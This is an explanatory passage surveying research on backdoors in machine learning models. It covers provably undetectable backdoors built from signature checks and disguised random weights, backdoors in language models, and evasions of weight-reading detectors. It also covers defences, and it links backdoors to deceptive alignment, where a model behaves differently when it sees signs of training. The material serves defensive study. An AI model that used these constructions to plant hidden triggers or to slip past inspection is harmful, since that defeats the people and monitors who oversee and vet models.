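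Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight difference and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The backdoor made a small code-writing model (270 million parameters) send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one model in 100 contained such a backdoor, about 28% of the reviewer's alarms would be real. Unlike a replay, the reviewer could take into account whether a change was intended. When the description said that the new address was intended, the reviewer correctly left 46 of the 47 unflagged.

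But the reviewer found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. It did better when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, catching 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. For this backdoor, at least, running the model was more informative than reading its weights.

A backdoor may also lie outside the strongest directions. In three of Bulut's models, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's output matrix. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knows the method. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar's method also worked on most models whose attackers had left the layers it reads unchanged or had retrained them on clean data. Two other evasions defeated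 it every time without having to weaken the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some networks, no efficient test can find the backdoor.

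## Undetectable backdoors: a proof that some tampering cannot be found

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by altering a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, and then sell approvals. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some kinds of model, the bank cannot tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor, even if it reads every parameter.

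### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. One is honest. The other returns a model together with a secret key, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly to reverse the model's decision. A test is any program that receives a model from one of the two procedures and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the absolute value of

(share of backdoored models rejected) − (share of honest models rejected)

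The second share is the false alarm rate. A test that rejects everything catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero. Deciding by coin toss also gives an advantage of zero.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Let n be a number the attacker can raise to increase security, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test that catches half of the backdoored models will also reject about half of the honest ones, wherever the monitor sets the threshold. A test with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every key.

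A black-box tester can only choose inputs and observe the model's answers, while a white-box tester can read all the parameters. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because anyone who has the parameters can also run the model.

### A trigger that needs a digital signature

In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer can use the private key to produce a short code, called a signature, for any message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid one without the private key should be infeasible.

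Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an ordinary model. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. It contains only the public key, which it uses to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives its usual answer.

The original and the altered model agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. A black-box test can therefore tell them apart only if one of its queries contains a valid signature, and its advantage cannot exceed the probability of that happening. If the advantage were more than negligible, a forger could run the test and find a valid signature among its queries. This would break the signature scheme, so no such test exists if the scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions (functions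 that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

The construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. A bank that collected many fraudulent applications couldn't use them to make new ones. But someone who reads the parameters may notice the signature check, even though they can't produce an input that triggers it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implements the idea for image classifiers and lists its main drawbacks as the extra computation and the need to keep the parameters hidden.

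Further training may leave the backdoor intact. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so in typical versions the parameters of the check have a slope of zero, like v in the two-parameter example. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network with a yes-or-no output can be made immune to gradient steps by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one parameter affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every slope is zero. The proof doesn't cover weight decay, and the trick would be easy to notice because fine-tuning would have no effect on the model.

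### Honest training from disguised random numbers

The white-box result is more troubling for a monitor, because the trainer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random, and training never changes them. Hidden unit i computes

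φᵢ(x) = cos(2π·(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, gᵢ·x is the sum of their products with the inputs, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the decision depends on whether the sum of all the wᵢ·φᵢ(x) is positive or negative.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret list s and draws the gᵢ from a disguised distribution, in which every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for one unit and 0.3 for another, so the cosines are 0.81 and −0.31. With output weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 0.24 and the model approves the loan. If gᵢ·s is 2.5 for the first unit and −1.5 for the second, adding s changes the cosines to −0.81 and 0.31.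 The sum becomes −0.24, and the model rejects the loan. This works for any output weights, provided the original sum is not too close to zero.

The disguised lists look normally distributed in every direction except s, along which they form thin slices. Nobody without the key knows which direction to check, and the number of directions to search grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The proof shows that any detector could be used to solve a known hard problem, which is to tell whether a collection of lists is normal or disguised. Someone could use the lists as a model's hidden weights, train the output weights in the usual way and run the detector on the finished model. Clean and backdoored models differ only in these lists, so the detector would distinguish normal lists from disguised ones with the same advantage it has in distinguishing the models.

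Telling the lists apart is a variant of Continuous Learning With Errors. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of a regular grid with very many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and if they are right, no efficient detector exists.

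Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The backdoor makes the weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction with few nonzero entries. The proof assumes that the planted clique problem, finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph, is hard.

A run with disguised random numbers would pass an exact replay or a zero-knowledge proof, just as a run with planted documents does. In Proof-of-Learning, the monitor also checks that the starting parameters look like random draws, but for these networks no efficient statistical check can tell the disguised draws from genuine ones.

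### Which networks the proofs cover

The white-box proofs from 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that these weights come from a known distribution, which gives a clear standard for an honest network. The weights of a pre-trained network have no known distribution. Gradient descent also normally changes the hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive those changes.

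The random-features backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. The hidden key therefore gives the trainer no power that others lack.

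Two papers from May 2026 deal with models closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the hidden sparse direction to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* covers both convolutional networks and transformers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this work uses different assumptions and supports its claims partly with experiments.

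Bogdanov and colleagues' own result applies to deep networks and holds even against tests with unlimited time. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the inputs into far fewer numbers, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer can train the later layers freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

The backdoor is a list z of ones and minus ones that the first layer maps almost to zero. Suppose the layer has only one output, 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄. Adding (1, −1, −1, 1) to the inputs changes the output by 3 − 5 − 2 + 4 = 0, so the rest of the network receives the same value as before. Finding such a list is easy with four inputs but should be infeasible with thousands of inputs and many outputs. However, a trainer who picks z first can sample the layer's weights to fit it, and can then produce two very different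 inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

Honest random matrices also have such lists, although nobody knows them, so the dishonest matrix is hardly unusual. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any test has an advantage of at most √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m the number of outputs. For a million inputs and 100 outputs, this is 1%, which isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage. An inspector would need on the order of 10,000 independent models from the same trainer to detect the tampering reliably.

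### Language models

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. The honest models in the comparison must also contain scrambled programs, which ordinary gradient descent would not produce. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer. No efficient search can find the trigger, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

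Both methods require control over the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant training examples has less power. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot use planted examples to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

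Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels of the examples, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It doesn't cover planted texts that the attacker optimised using the secret. The defender also needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger, which they may not have before the first attack. So backdoors from planted documents can still be very hard to find in practice.

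### The assumptions in December 2026

| Construction | Tests that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any classifier | Efficient black-box tests | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Efficient white-box tests | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU units | Efficient white-box tests | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Fixed random first layer | All tests, except for a small advantage | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to stop others from finding a backdoor |

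Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptography and that nobody expected them to, which now looks too confident.

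The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. This is mildly reassuring about the assumption behind the random-features result, because much of post-quantum cryptography relies on lattice problems. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days earlier with seven other companies, including Google and Microsoft, also supported a faster move to those standards. The companies evidently still trust the standards, but that does not prove the standards are secure.

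The 5 December statement names no algorithms. Even if the weaknesses affect a widely used signature scheme, the signature result still holds as long as some other scheme is secure. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof for random Fourier features would fail. The fixed random layers would remain just as hard to detect, but others might be able to find lists like z.

### Randomness that the trainer cannot choose

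A trainer who doesn't control the random numbers can't disguise them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to arrange this:

- the customer supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that they came from the declared distribution;
- several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

In a simple version of the third method, each server first publishes a fingerprint of a secret random number, and then the servers reveal their numbers and add them up. The fingerprints stop servers from changing their numbers afterwards, so the last digits of the sum are random if at least one of the numbers is.

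*Training Witnesses* requires the verifier to know the starting parameters. To catch this attack, the verifier must also know how the trainer drew them, because the values themselves look normal. Choi and colleagues' method would meet this requirement by deriving the starting parameters from the dataset's fingerprint. A trainer who altered the dataset to get different parameters would only get another ordinary draw.

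Controlled randomness works when the customer specifies the algorithm and buys only computing power. If the company also designs the training method, it can hide the tampering in that method. Controlled randomness also can't help with a finished model whose training nobody recorded.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues studied one called smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This works against triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate.

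*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) estimates the right answer at a suspicious input without querying the model there or nearby. Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 1, but the attacker has made the model answer 1,000 at x = 3 and at every point nearby. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The model may also give false answers at some random points, so the defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt most points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

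When there are many inputs, the defender queries random points on a line through the suspicious point. The number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs, n, whereas learning a linear function takes at least on the order of n examples. This method is less accurate, because extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the guaranteed limit on the error grows by a factor of 20n, or 2,000 for 100 inputs.

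The paper extends the method to polynomials, where it loses much more accuracy. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the method can produce a complete clean model. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their importance on fresh data.

All these guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random examples. They also require the true answers to be close to a function of the right kind, on inputs with a known distribution. The defender usually has to assume this second condition, and nobody can describe ordinary language in this way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* therefore calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

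### Recognising a trigger at run time

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model, then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must change the model's answer on the trigger while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must decide which.

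The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can train new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and take a vote among their answers for the given input. Most of the samples contain no altered answers, so a vote that disagrees with the suspect model suggests that the input contains the trigger. The chance of a mistake is roughly ε, the fraction of answers the attacker changes, times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that this class of models can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the defender errs about 0.1% of the time, ignoring constants. For a network with billions of parameters, the VC dimension can also be in the billions, so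 the theorem helps only against extremely rare triggers.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models, the defence is efficient too. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, the chance of reaching a particular answer that takes 30 questions is only about one in a billion, so the defender can reject inputs that need too many questions, without training anything.

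If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for all programs of moderate size. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a scrambled program whose answers look random. The attacker reverses one answer and scrambles the program again, and nobody can efficiently tell that this answer is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and stops when there are none. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled programs, although trained networks may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. The developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to find the trigger. Even in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key from which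 the attacker built the original program could easily recognise the false answer.
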